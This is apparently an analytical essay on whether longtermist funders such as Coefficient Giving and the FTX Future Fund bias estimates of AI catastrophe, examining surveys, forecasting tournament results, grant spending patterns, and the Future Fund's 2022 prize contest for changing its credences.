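Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the survey. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and critics suspected that this had influenced the questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from a doomer's point of view. Some questions asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

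Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that at least one survey should ask whether AI researchers worry about extinction. She pointed out that she had written one of the best-known collections of arguments against expecting extinction, and said her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought.

These critics describe a different funding effect, in which respondents have nothing to gain from a high number but a funder can still influence the result by paying for a particular question. The tournament's organisers found evidence that wording can matter a great deal. When they surveyed members of the public about extinction, people who answered in odds (such as 1 in 1,000) gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee, speaking personally, expected this to affect experts and superforecasters less. But even a small fraction of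 that effect would be larger than the gap between the estimates of machine-learning researchers and safety researchers.

Another problem is that only roughly 14% of the about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited replied. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and suggested that junior people and people keen to be heard were more likely to answer. In the extreme case where everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 5%, only 7% of those invited would have answered 5% or higher, compared with half of those who replied.

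The table puts the main results together.

| Group | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | Carlsmith's catastrophe by 2070 | 1% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Machine-learning researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI at any time | 10% |
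| Bensinger's respondents, 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI doesn't do what was intended | 30% |

Estimates rise as the groups get closer to the funded field, but the questions also get broader. Nobody has put all these answers on the same scale, so the true gap could be much smaller than the 80-fold difference between the top and bottom rows.

### Whose short-term forecasts came true

Low estimates from outsiders are evidence that the field's estimates are inflated only if the outsiders are good judges of AI. By late 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened in AI.

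| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four outcomes were independent, their combined probability would be about 65 times as high on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'. But all four reflect the same rapid progress in language models. Counting them as a single observation gives a ratio of about three, and the right figure is probably closer to three than to 65.

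This weakens the argument that the field's estimates must be inflated because superforecasters gave lower ones. The two groups disagreed partly about the speed of AI progress, and the experts, who expected it to be faster, were closer to the truth. If money had led the experts to exaggerate AI progress, their forecasts should have been too high, but they were still too low.

Still, the experts' success doesn't show that they were right about extinction. The groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions, and both overestimated green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The experts also overestimated carbon dioxide capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Different specialists made the green technology and AI forecasts, but experts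 seem to have expected faster change than the superforecasters did in several technologies, and in AI that expectation proved right.

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk. A commenter pointed out that some forecasters with excellent records, including the Samotsvety team and the Metaculus community, give higher estimates for AI than the average superforecaster does. The Metaculus community put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' median. These few examples show that skilled forecasters don't always give low estimates.

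More questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts gave it 9%.

### What a cleaner test would need

To detect a funding effect, researchers would have to record people's estimates before and after they gain or lose a grant. Applicants who narrowly win or miss a grant would make a good comparison, because they should have similar beliefs and abilities. If the two groups' estimates are the same when they apply but differ a year later, the grant is a likely cause.

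This would also require fewer people than a one-off survey. Suppose that different people's estimates typically vary by a factor of ten, while one person's estimate typically changes by a factor of three over a year. If grants double estimates, a researcher who measures changes over a year would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. A one-off survey would need about 170 in each group, and still couldn't rule out selection.

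The collapse of FTX created an unusual opportunity to test whether funding affects estimates. Tournament participants made their last forecasts by 31 October 2022, less than two weeks before the Future Fund's staff resigned, and people with FTX grants then lost their funding for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. A follow-up could have compared any affected experts with colleagues who had other income. The comparison group would have been necessary because ChatGPT appeared a few weeks later and could have changed everyone's estimate. The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund in 2026 creates a similar but smaller opportunity.

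Researchers could also test for exaggeration by asking people the same question twice, once anonymously and once in a form that a funder will read. They should randomise the order and ask for both odds and percentages. Including people who have left the field would help, since their estimates could show whether doubters leave or people become doubtful after leaving.

The Forecasting Research Institute has also used adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. This can identify the assumptions that divide them, but not whether a salary influenced those assumptions. The institute's planned panel of experts, who would forecast AI progress repeatedly, is a more promising way to study the influence of salaries, provided that the institute also asks them to estimate the risk of catastrophe and say who pays them.

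## Does the money follow the highest estimates?

If longtermist funders reward high estimates, the most money should go to the causes with the highest estimated probabilities of catastrophe and to the people who give those estimates. Spending by cause fits this pattern fairly well with Toby Ord's probabilities, but badly with the superforecasters'. There is less evidence on individual grantees, and most of it suggests that giving higher estimates doesn't bring them more money.

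### Spending by cause

By 2014 Open Philanthropy had looked briefly at climate change, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons, antibiotic resistance, biological threats and atomically precise manufacturing. It guessed, with very limited confidence, that new technologies were significantly more likely than nature to cause a global catastrophe. Good Ventures later published a list of major focus areas that includes AI and biosecurity but not nuclear war, asteroids or volcanoes.

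Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the recent totals. Fieldbuilding means training people and helping new organisations start.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

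The three-factor framework gives a rough idea of the budgets a funder would set if it took the probabilities at face value. Suppose that doubling a field's budget removes the same share of its risk in every field and at every budget size. The good done by the last dollar in a field is then proportional to the field's risk divided by its budget. A funder that wants its last dollar to do equal good in every field should therefore make budgets proportional to risks. Coefficient Giving tries to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them, according to Alexander Berger's letter.

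The table shows the budgets that would match AI spending in 2025. The last column shows what Coefficient Giving actually spent.

| Risk | Matching budget on Ord's estimates | Matching budget on the superforecasters' estimates | Coefficient Giving in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $351 million | $351 million | $351 million |
| Engineered pandemics | $116 million | $9 million | $65 million (all biosecurity) |
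| Nuclear war | $3.5 million | $68 million | no programme |
| Natural disasters | $0.35 million | $4 million | no programme |

The pattern makes sense under Ord's estimates, which put AI first and biosecurity second. They would justify so little money for the other two risks that a large foundation could reasonably leave those to other funders. Under the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war should get about seven times as much as engineered pandemics, but Coefficient Giving gives more to engineered pandemics.

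The rule applies to the world's total spending on a risk, though, so a funder only has to make up any shortfall. Governments and other foundations already pay for work on nuclear weapons, and their spending may cover the $68 million. If it does, even a funder who agreed with the superforecasters could have a good reason not to fund more.

Older grants show a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy had spent over $450 million on AI risk by early 2025, about 30 times the $15.3 million in nuclear grants that Vasco Grilo counted from funders linked to effective altruism. Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war, while both groups in the forecasting tournament put it at about five times. The ratio of AI to nuclear funding is therefore lower than Ord's risk ratio but much higher than the tournament's.

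Coefficient Giving dates its first work on AI safety to 2015, five years before Ord published *The Precipice*, so his figures can't have caused it to choose AI. More likely, the funder's early staff and Ord drew on the same arguments from the same small group of people. The staff estimates from Carlsmith and Beckstead don't settle whether money follows the highest estimates, because they covered AI without a matching set for other risks. The Future Fund also made AI a top priority, but it closed too soon for anyone to see whether its spending would have changed with its estimates.

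### Why AI spending has grown

Coefficient Giving expects to spend about six times as much on AI in 2026 as it did in 2024. If a higher probability of an AI catastrophe were the reason, its spending on AI should have grown faster than its spending on other causes.

AI received 5.6 times as much as biosecurity from Coefficient Giving in 2024 and 5.4 times as much in 2025, so the ratio barely changed. The 2026 figures for the two can't be compared because they don't cover the same months. But AI has gained on everything else. Its share of the funder's total rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to a third in 2025, and will be about half in 2026 if the year's giving reaches the expected $2 billion. Funding for the two existential risks has therefore grown together, which could mean that the funder now worries more about both, or that it had more money and found more to spend it on.

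Coefficient Giving cites two reasons for the urgency of its AI work. The first is that many experts now think transformative AI could arrive within a few years, and the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking also expects it sooner than before, after watching AI capabilities and company revenues rise. The second is that it expects many new donors. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years, and a bigger field will be able to use the new donations well.

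Neither reason is a probability of catastrophe, though the first is closely related to one, because AI that arrives sooner leaves less time to make it safe. An applicant who wanted to impress Coefficient Giving in 2026 might therefore do better by predicting that AI will arrive early than by predicting catastrophe. That would be a safer incentive for the funder, which could soon check a forecast that AI is three years away.

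The growth also surprised the funder. In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time helping to create new organisations. In August alone Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It had meanwhile simplified its approvals and encouraged grantees to ask for more. Staff time is still the main limit on its AI giving.

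Coefficient Giving's public appeals don't mention a probability either. Its *Project Tailwind* (2026), a call for people to found new AI safety organisations, argues that the world is not ready for transformative AI and that nobody has taken charge of some critical problems. Cari Tuna's reasons, given in Forbes India's *Change agents*, were that competition pushes companies to develop AI as fast as possible, while managing its risks requires coordination between companies and countries.

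### Money that existential risk can't compete for

Coefficient Giving sets aside a share of its budget for each moral outlook and compares causes mainly within each share. This practice, called worldview diversification, limits how much any estimate can change the budget. A funder that instead compared every cause by its effect on the far future might give everything to existential risk.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion and reserves half for people and animals alive today. It divides the other half among AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war in proportion to Ord's estimates, so AI gets $373 million. If its estimate for AI then doubles from 10% to 20%, AI gets $427 million, an increase of about 14%. All of the extra $54 million comes from pandemics and nuclear war. The half reserved for people and animals alive today, which would fund work such as malaria programmes, stays the same.

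The share reserved for global health is substantial. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million in 2026 for opportunities that GiveWell recommends. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces a pledge to pay for mosquito nets with gains from those investments. According to Forbes India, global health has received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's total giving.

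The shares can change, however. AI went from a quarter of the budget to half in two years, and Berger writes in his letter that some budget decisions still force a choice between worldviews. An advocate who convinced the leadership that AI was more dangerous or closer than they had thought could gain far more than $54 million. Berger, who used to run the global health side, writes that he at first doubted that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues believed. He attributes his change of mind to the pace of AI progress.

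### Which AI researchers get the grants

A funder comparing two AI safety proposals will normally use its own probability of catastrophe for both. That probability then cancels out, and the funder favors the proposal that would remove the larger share of the risk.

An applicant who gives such a funder a high estimate of the danger helps every rival in the field just as much. The high estimate helps the field compete with other causes, but the individual applicant gains little from it. A researcher who studies one particular way that AI could go wrong is an exception, because a higher probability for that scenario makes their project look better than other AI projects.

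The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the obvious test case because its staff gave by far the highest estimates in Rob Bensinger's survey. The investor Peter Thiel was once its lead donor, according to Campos and Schiff. Open Philanthropy made several grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, although it had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research when it made the first grant.

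MIRI does not appear among the grants that Coefficient Giving chose to highlight in 2026:

| Recipient | Work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving | Research on making AI pursue the goals people intend | $160 million |
| Redwood Research | Technical safety research | over $70 million for two years |
| Epoch AI | Data and analysis on AI progress | $68 million for three years |
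| An institute founded by Jacob Tsimerman | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety | $10 million to start |

The grant to Resolution is the largest that Coefficient Giving has made for AI safety. If grants simply went to the groups with the highest estimates, MIRI should be near the top of this list. It isn't on the list, but that doesn't show that the funder thinks MIRI's estimates are too high. The funder may think that MIRI's projects are weak, or that a catastrophe MIRI's staff consider nearly certain would be hard for any grant to prevent. The list also gives only highlights and leaves out most grants.

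None of the four recipients campaigns for a halt to AI development. Tuna and Moskovitz did give $1 million about a decade ago to the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI training runs. Because the gift came years before the letter, it is weak evidence of whether they would fund such a campaign. Their foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. Both companies presented themselves as unusually careful about safety, but they were also trying to build the technology. Forbes India reports that the couple moved the Anthropic stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025, partly to dispel any appearance of a conflict of interest.

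Testing whether funders favor high estimates would require data on rejected applicants as well as successful ones. Suppose a funder publishes 100 grants, 80 to people with high estimates of the probability of catastrophe and 20 to people with low ones. If 160 people with high estimates and 40 with low ones applied, half of each group succeeded. If 100 of each applied, those with high estimates were four times as likely to succeed. The published list would be the same in both cases. Funders don't publish their rejections, and grant announcements rarely include the applicant's estimate.

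### Grants to people who disagree

Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, answered the charge of favouritism in his *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024). He said the organisation had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with it about fundamental premises of its work on catastrophic risk, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. He also said that grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes campaigned for nearly opposite policies.

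If the statement is accurate, doubting the risk does not disqualify an applicant, but we can't infer from it how likely doubters are to get a grant or how much they get. Muehlhauser linked to one example of a doubter but did not provide a list or any sums. His claim could be true even if doubters received a few hundred small scholarships and nearly all the money went to believers. The hundreds of people he mentions may also include some who think Open Philanthropy is not worried enough.

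He also wrote that Open Philanthropy was very unsure how large the risk from AI was, which dangers were worst and what would reduce them. It had therefore spent most of its AI money on developing talent and basic research, and much less on pushing for particular solutions. A funder that wanted only alarming conclusions would have little reason to pay for research on a question it claimed was already settled.

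Muehlhauser's view is hard to describe with one number. He has written that, by his own reasoning, superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, and that he has thought so since 2010. When he factors in other people's views, he is more agnostic. He wants those who are sure of disaster to argue their case loudly. His grantmaking could reflect either view, which is another reason outsiders can't match a grant to a probability.

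He mentioned Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, as an example of basic research. The founders of Mechanize, who published the critical essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, worked at Epoch before leaving to speed up AI. Coefficient Giving kept funding Epoch after they left. Its renewed grant is worth more than double its support over the previous four years, so the yearly rate has at least roughly tripled.

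This is decent evidence that a grantee can employ sceptics without losing its main funder. It is weaker evidence that the funder pays for scepticism, because the Mechanize founders had left before the renewal. Either side can also use Epoch's data. Someone who expects AI soon can point to its charts of rapid progress, as Coefficient Giving does.

### Long shots and trusted people

Some grant decisions depend much more on whether a project will succeed than on the size of the risk. Open Philanthropy calls its approach hits-based giving. It accepts that many grants will fail, because a few very large successes can make up for them.

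Coefficient Giving counts MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, among its hits. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to what was then a side project run by students linked to Stanford. The first group had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

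For a grant like this, a grantmaker's judgement of the students could easily matter more than their estimate of the risk from AI. At $100 million per basis point (0.01 percentage points) of risk, $250,000 has to remove 0.0025 basis points on average. If the programme had one chance in 100 of succeeding, success would have to remove a quarter of a basis point, which is one part in 800 of a 2% risk or one part in 8,000 of a 20% risk. The higher estimate therefore makes the grant ten times as easy to justify. But one grantmaker might have given the students one chance in ten of succeeding and another one chance in 1,000, which is a hundredfold difference.

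Trust also allows a funder to decide quickly. Coefficient Giving approved the grant to Tsimerman, who has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, 12 days after first talking to him. A typical Coefficient Giving grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Time is also short at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had worked far more than the required hours as an evaluator for the fund and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

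These habits have their own bias. Grantmakers find it easier to trust people they know, or friends of people they know, and in this field most of those people are worried about AI. People who doubt the danger could lose out on grants even if nobody asked for their estimates.

### What Good Ventures would not fund

What gets funded also depends on the donor's own preferences. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas and not enter new causes in the near term. The exits amounted to less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one field. Five percent of the $575 million it gave through Open Philanthropy in 2023 would be about $29 million.

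Good Ventures said it was leaving some causes because working on so many had stretched its leaders too thin, and they wanted to concentrate on work they believed in and had time for. It stressed that the decision was its own, not that of Open Philanthropy's staff, and accepted that it was probably leaving significant opportunities unfunded. The areas it left included the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates. It also declined to start funding research on whether AI systems could have moral status, which Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore.

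Moskovitz discussed the decision at length with critics online. He said that making grants caused him stress and used up his energy and political influence, which were scarcer than money. Good Ventures had chosen to stop funding areas where it had little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. He didn't want to find he had paid to give a platform to someone he loathed. He also suggested that if the rationalists wanted more freedom in how they spent their grants, they should find funders who shared more of their outlook.

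Some rationalists, including people at MIRI, give very high estimates of AI risk. Moskovitz's retreat from their community is the clearest case of a major funder pulling back from a group that includes some of the most worried people. By his account, he objected to what the community was willing to host and to the trouble this caused him, not to its beliefs about AI, so probabilities had little to do with his decision.

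Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist organisation Lightcone, replied to Muehlhauser that such limits create incentives of their own. He argued that founders had a strong reason not to work with conservatives, because Good Ventures was reluctant to fund groups on the political right and other donors turned down most of the grants that Open Philanthropy sent them. Habryka also thought that a group could lose its grant for publicly criticising Moskovitz, even though Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its own critics. He expected Open Philanthropy's cost-effectiveness estimates to be less accurate wherever Good Ventures cared about its reputation, because staff could not keep disagreeing with their main donor.

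Muehlhauser answered that Good Ventures did fund work that engaged with Republicans. He said millions of dollars were available for right-of-centre groups, but that his team had found too few good projects despite years of searching. Habryka didn't believe this and thought Muehlhauser rarely met the people who could do the work. An outsider can't tell who was right. If a funder has a reputation for refusing a kind of project, few people will propose one, and the funder will honestly report a shortage.

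They also disagreed about how much the main donor's preferences mattered. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, and Muehlhauser said this was wrong. Other donors matter more now than they did in 2024. In 2025 they supplied over $200 million, or about a fifth, of the slightly more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed. Good Ventures also relaxed its limits in October 2025, when it agreed to consider research on the moral status of AI and a wider range of right-of-centre policy work.

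Habryka objects to a different incentive from the one critics of high estimates describe. A group that depends on one rich couple has a reason to avoid embarrassing them, which could make it sound less alarmed as easily as more, depending on what embarrasses the couple.

### The funders of 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* explained that its main donor, Good Ventures, was approaching its target level of spending, so Open Philanthropy had begun to advise other donors on a large scale. Several funders have since expanded. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million, much less than Coefficient Giving.

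Lightcone Commons expected to make about $20 million in grants in its first round in 2026. In its S-process, each evaluator draws a curve for every organisation, showing how valuable the next dollar would be at each level of funding. An evaluator's probability of catastrophe could affect these curves. The evaluators then take turns giving money to whichever organisation's next dollar they value most. For example, if an evaluator thinks the first dollars to one group are worth 10 points each and dollars to another are always worth 6, the first group gets all of that evaluator's money until the value of its next dollar falls to 6.

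An evaluator who doubled their estimate of AI risk would double the height of every curve for work on AI. If all the applicants worked on AI, their ranking and the grants would stay the same, so the estimate matters only when AI projects compete with something else.

The Lightcone Commons application form doesn't ask for a probability. According to thezvi in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), applicants have to describe their work, how they would use the money and who is involved, and give some practical details. Habryka, who launched the platform, warns donors that applicants have an incentive to pitch themselves aggressively, which often makes evaluation adversarial. His warning is about the quality of projects, and a false claim about quality can make one applicant stand out from the rest.

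The largest new source of money is the AI industry. Smith's interview with Berger described a philanthropy boom of $40 billion, and Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that $40 billion a year depended on two companies' stock market listings. Mowshowitz expects people who can sell shares in Anthropic and OpenAI to want to fund work on AI risks, among other causes. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, counts the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI, and employees of the leading AI companies among the field's sources of money.

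People who earn money from AI don't necessarily spend it on preventing a catastrophe. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes Moskovitz and Tallinn as donors to research on whether AI could threaten humanity, but Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave $14 million to a $60 million study of what people do with unconditional cash. Anthropic and the Gates Foundation have committed $200 million to programmes that use Anthropic's AI, mostly for health workers, vaccine research and farmers.

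Donors who work at AI companies also have mixed incentives. Their shares are worth more if investors expect AI to be powerful and profitable, and might be worth less if governments came to think AI was likely to kill everyone. A charity that wants their money may do best by saying that AI will be extremely powerful and that the danger is serious but manageable.

This money could disappear even if the estimates didn't change. Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI. One of the people he consulted guessed that the chance was at least 10%. Another suggested that the loss might matter less, because money for AI safety would be needed less urgently if AI had stalled.

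## Prizes for changing a funder's estimate

A funder that worries about rewarding high estimates can offer money to anyone who shows that its own estimate is wrong. Two longtermist funders have tried this. The FTX Future Fund announced a contest in September 2022 but collapsed before judging it. Open Philanthropy ran a much smaller one in 2023 and paid its winners.

### What the Future Fund offered

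Beckstead opened the contest on 23 September 2022, with a deadline of 23 December. The largest awards were for analysis that moved his credence in one of three propositions past a published threshold.

| Proposition | Credence | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity goes extinct or loses most of its future potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
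| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no award |

The fund defined AGI by its effects. It asked entrants to imagine a world in which, for any job a human can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would have arrived once AI caused a transformation as profound as that world would undergo. Human extinction caused by AI could also count, even without an economic boom. When a commenter asked about a person who used a narrow AI tool to design a deadly virus, Beckstead said he wouldn't count it, but probably would if the AI had formed the intention itself and released the virus without human direction.

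Smaller awards didn't depend on the thresholds. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the three questions, and the same for a standard critique of its position. For example, it said that Carlsmith's report would have won the first award and that a 2011 piece by Robin Hanson might have won the second. It also guaranteed $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of the next three to ten entries, so it would pay at least $195,000 even if no entry changed its mind.

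To check its own fairness, the fund planned to have Good Judgment choose a panel of superforecasters to review some of the most popular or nominated entries. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the large prizes and the fund had refused it, the fund would pay the entrant $200,000 or more, for up to one entrant per proposition. An entrant who deserved $1.5 million might therefore get only $200,000. The fund acknowledged that entrants might want such a panel because people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI might not admit that the spending was a mistake.

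Beckstead also wanted to test a common complaint, that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AI but didn't think it was worth the effort. A $1.5 million prize would give them an incentive to explain it.

### Which way the prize leaned

A Bayes factor can measure the distance to each threshold. It is how many times more likely some evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if another is. Suppose a study of AI systems has a 70% chance of a reassuring result if AGI would be safe, and a 30% chance if AGI would lead to catastrophe. A reassuring result then has a Bayes factor of 2.3 in favour of safety. Beckstead's 15% corresponds to odds of 15 to 85, or 0.176. Dividing by 2.3 gives odds of about 0.076, or a probability of about 7%, so one such study would be enough for the $500,000 prize.

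The table gives the factor needed for each award. These factors and the chances in the last column are calculated from Beckstead's thresholds, but he did not publish either himself.

| Proposition and starting credence | Award | Factor needed to lower it | Factor needed to raise it | Chance of reaching the lower threshold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe given AGI, 15% | $500,000 | 2.3 (to 7%) | 3.1 (to 35%) | 71% |
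| Catastrophe given AGI, 15% | $1.5 million | 5.7 (to 3%) | 17 (to 75%) | 83% |
| AGI by 2043, 20% | $500,000 | 2.3 (to 10%) | 3.3 (to 45%) | 71% |
| AGI by 2043, 20% | $1.5 million | 8.1 (to 3%) | 12 (to 75%) | 76% |
| AGI by 2100, 60% | $500,000 | 3.5 (to 30%) | no award | |

The last column assumes that Beckstead's credence is unbiased. If so, he should expect new evidence to leave it unchanged on average, because if he expected it to rise, he should raise it now. Suppose that evidence keeps arriving until his credence moves from 15% to either 7% or 35%. For the average to stay at 15%, his credence must have a 5 in 7 chance of reaching 7% first, since 5/7 × 7% + 2/7 × 35% = 15%.

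The contest therefore favoured low estimates. Someone who only wanted the money would have done better to argue that the risk was small or that AGI was far off, especially for the $1.5 million awards. Critics of longtermist funding describe the opposite incentive.

The lean was a side effect of starting from a low number and is little evidence of what the fund hoped to hear. It also limits what anyone could have concluded from a win. Even if AGI would in fact lead to a catastrophe, honestly presented evidence would move an unbiased credence from 15% down to 7% before it reached 35% about a third of the time.

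One rule may have worked against sceptics. The fund would not reward an analysis it thought harmful to publish, and it warned entrants not to describe concrete ways to build AGI. A commenter pointed out that one of the better arguments for AGI arriving late is that today's systems lack some critical component that researchers are ignoring. To make that argument, an entrant would have to say what the component is, which the judges might consider dangerous.

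The thresholds also drew an objection from Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who commented on the Future Fund's announcement. He thought the fund should pay each entry a fixed price per bit (a Bayes factor of two) for moving the fund's credence. Under the fund's rules, two entries that crossed a threshold only in combination might earn nothing, or the second might win the whole prize. An entrant who found good evidence on both sides would also have a reason to leave out the evidence for one side. Measured per bit, the fund was offering about $600,000 for lowering its credence from 15% to 3% and about $370,000 for raising it from 15% to 75%.

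Owen Cotton-Barratt, who gave the three-factor framework its formal definitions, replied that moving a funder's estimate a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much to the funder as moving it all the way. He imagined a funder that splits its money evenly between two possibilities, such as early and late AGI. If its credence in early AGI rises from 50% to 51%, it moves 1% of its money, and that money does about 1% more good. If its credence rises by ten points, it moves 10% of its money, and that money does about 10% more good. The benefit therefore grows with the square of the change, at least when returns are logarithmic.

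Cotton-Barratt's reasoning supports large prizes for large changes, but not these particular thresholds. A rise from 15% to 35% is two and a half times as large, in percentage points, as a fall from 15% to 7%, so by that reasoning it should be worth several times as much to the fund, yet the prize for each was $500,000. Sempere accepted that big changes might be much more valuable, but still thought a funder should pay people for information rather than for changing its mind, because paying for changes creates more opportunities for distortion.

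### Objections to the contest

Beckstead invited people to predict why the contest might fail, and they gave many reasons. Guy Raveh thought it was strange to spend so much on changing one person's views when the fund could have asked for arguments that would persuade many people. The fund had already said that it was judging the contest itself because its own probabilities determined its grants, and that it wasn't claiming any authority for them. That is a fair reason to ask what would change the fund's mind, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the fund would owe up to $1.5 million each time it admitted a large mistake, and its decisions were final. David Thorstad suggested putting people who were less worried about AI on the main panel.

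Entrants also needed to know what the judge was unsure about. Oliver Habryka had started to write a case for a higher risk but got stuck, because he and Beckstead had probably read the same arguments and he couldn't tell which unstated belief they disagreed about. Beckstead pointed him to Carlsmith's premises and asked for reasons to change the probabilities. Another commenter, Yonatan Cale, worried that entrants would argue against views the fund didn't hold, and that the fund would then take its unclaimed $1.5 million as evidence that it was right.

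Beckstead had not explained why the existing reviews of Carlsmith's report had not persuaded him. This was a serious weakness, because an entrant could spend months answering the wrong question.

Linch, who had earlier asked what funders would pay to reduce risk by a basis point, thought three months was too short because most people have jobs and a new view of AI takes time to form. He expected a short contest to attract mainly people who already had an argument in mind or written down. He thought a contest of six months or a year would be more likely to produce something new, though he put less than 50% on the short deadline being the reason the contest would fail.

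How the fund would find good entries could have mattered more than the time limit. It didn't plan to read every entry and would rely partly on researchers it trusted. It also expected a winning argument to attract a lot of positive attention first. At the start, entrants had to post their work on the Effective Altruism Forum, LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where many readers already worry about AI. Geoffrey Miller defended this rule, saying that votes and comments would help the judges sort through possibly hundreds of entries. Raveh answered that the experts on those sites mostly shared the fund's views or were more pessimistic, so their votes would be biased.

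Some evidence supported Raveh's side. One commenter said that half the winners of an earlier Open Philanthropy contest for new causes had received almost no votes on the forum, and that they won only because the judges had promised to read every entry. The Future Fund did add a form for work published elsewhere, so a sceptical economist could enter without joining a forum, but still had to get the attention of people the fund trusted.

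The commenter weeatquince complained that many useful arguments couldn't win a large prize. An entrant might show that AI risk is high but impossible to reduce, that another cause deserves the money more, or that forecasts of this kind shouldn't carry much weight. Each of these could change the fund's grants without changing any of its three credences. Michael Dickens also argued that lowering the estimated risk from 15% to 1.5% has the same effect on the value of a dollar as multiplying the expected cost of solving the problem by ten. He thought it would be much easier to change someone's mind about the cost.

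Beckstead replied that the contest was an experiment, and that he had wanted to start with something the fund could explain and judge fairly cleanly. Dickens's point is still strong, because solvability is usually harder to estimate than the probability, and the fund had tied its biggest awards to the probability, the input that is easiest to state as a percentage.

Dickens also noticed that the fund's credence depended partly on how the fund itself would respond to the risk. If it came to believe that the risk was higher, it would spend more on safety, and the risk would fall. Suppose the risk is 40% with no extra spending, and a funder who believed this would spend enough to bring it down to 30%. The correct forecast is then 30%, which is below the 35% threshold, so an entrant who proved the 40% figure would have won nothing despite prompting much more spending on safety. The 40% figure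 is the useful one for deciding on grants, because it measures the risk before the funder acts. Miller suggested a version of the question that assumed no major increase in money or talent for AI safety, which would have fixed this problem.

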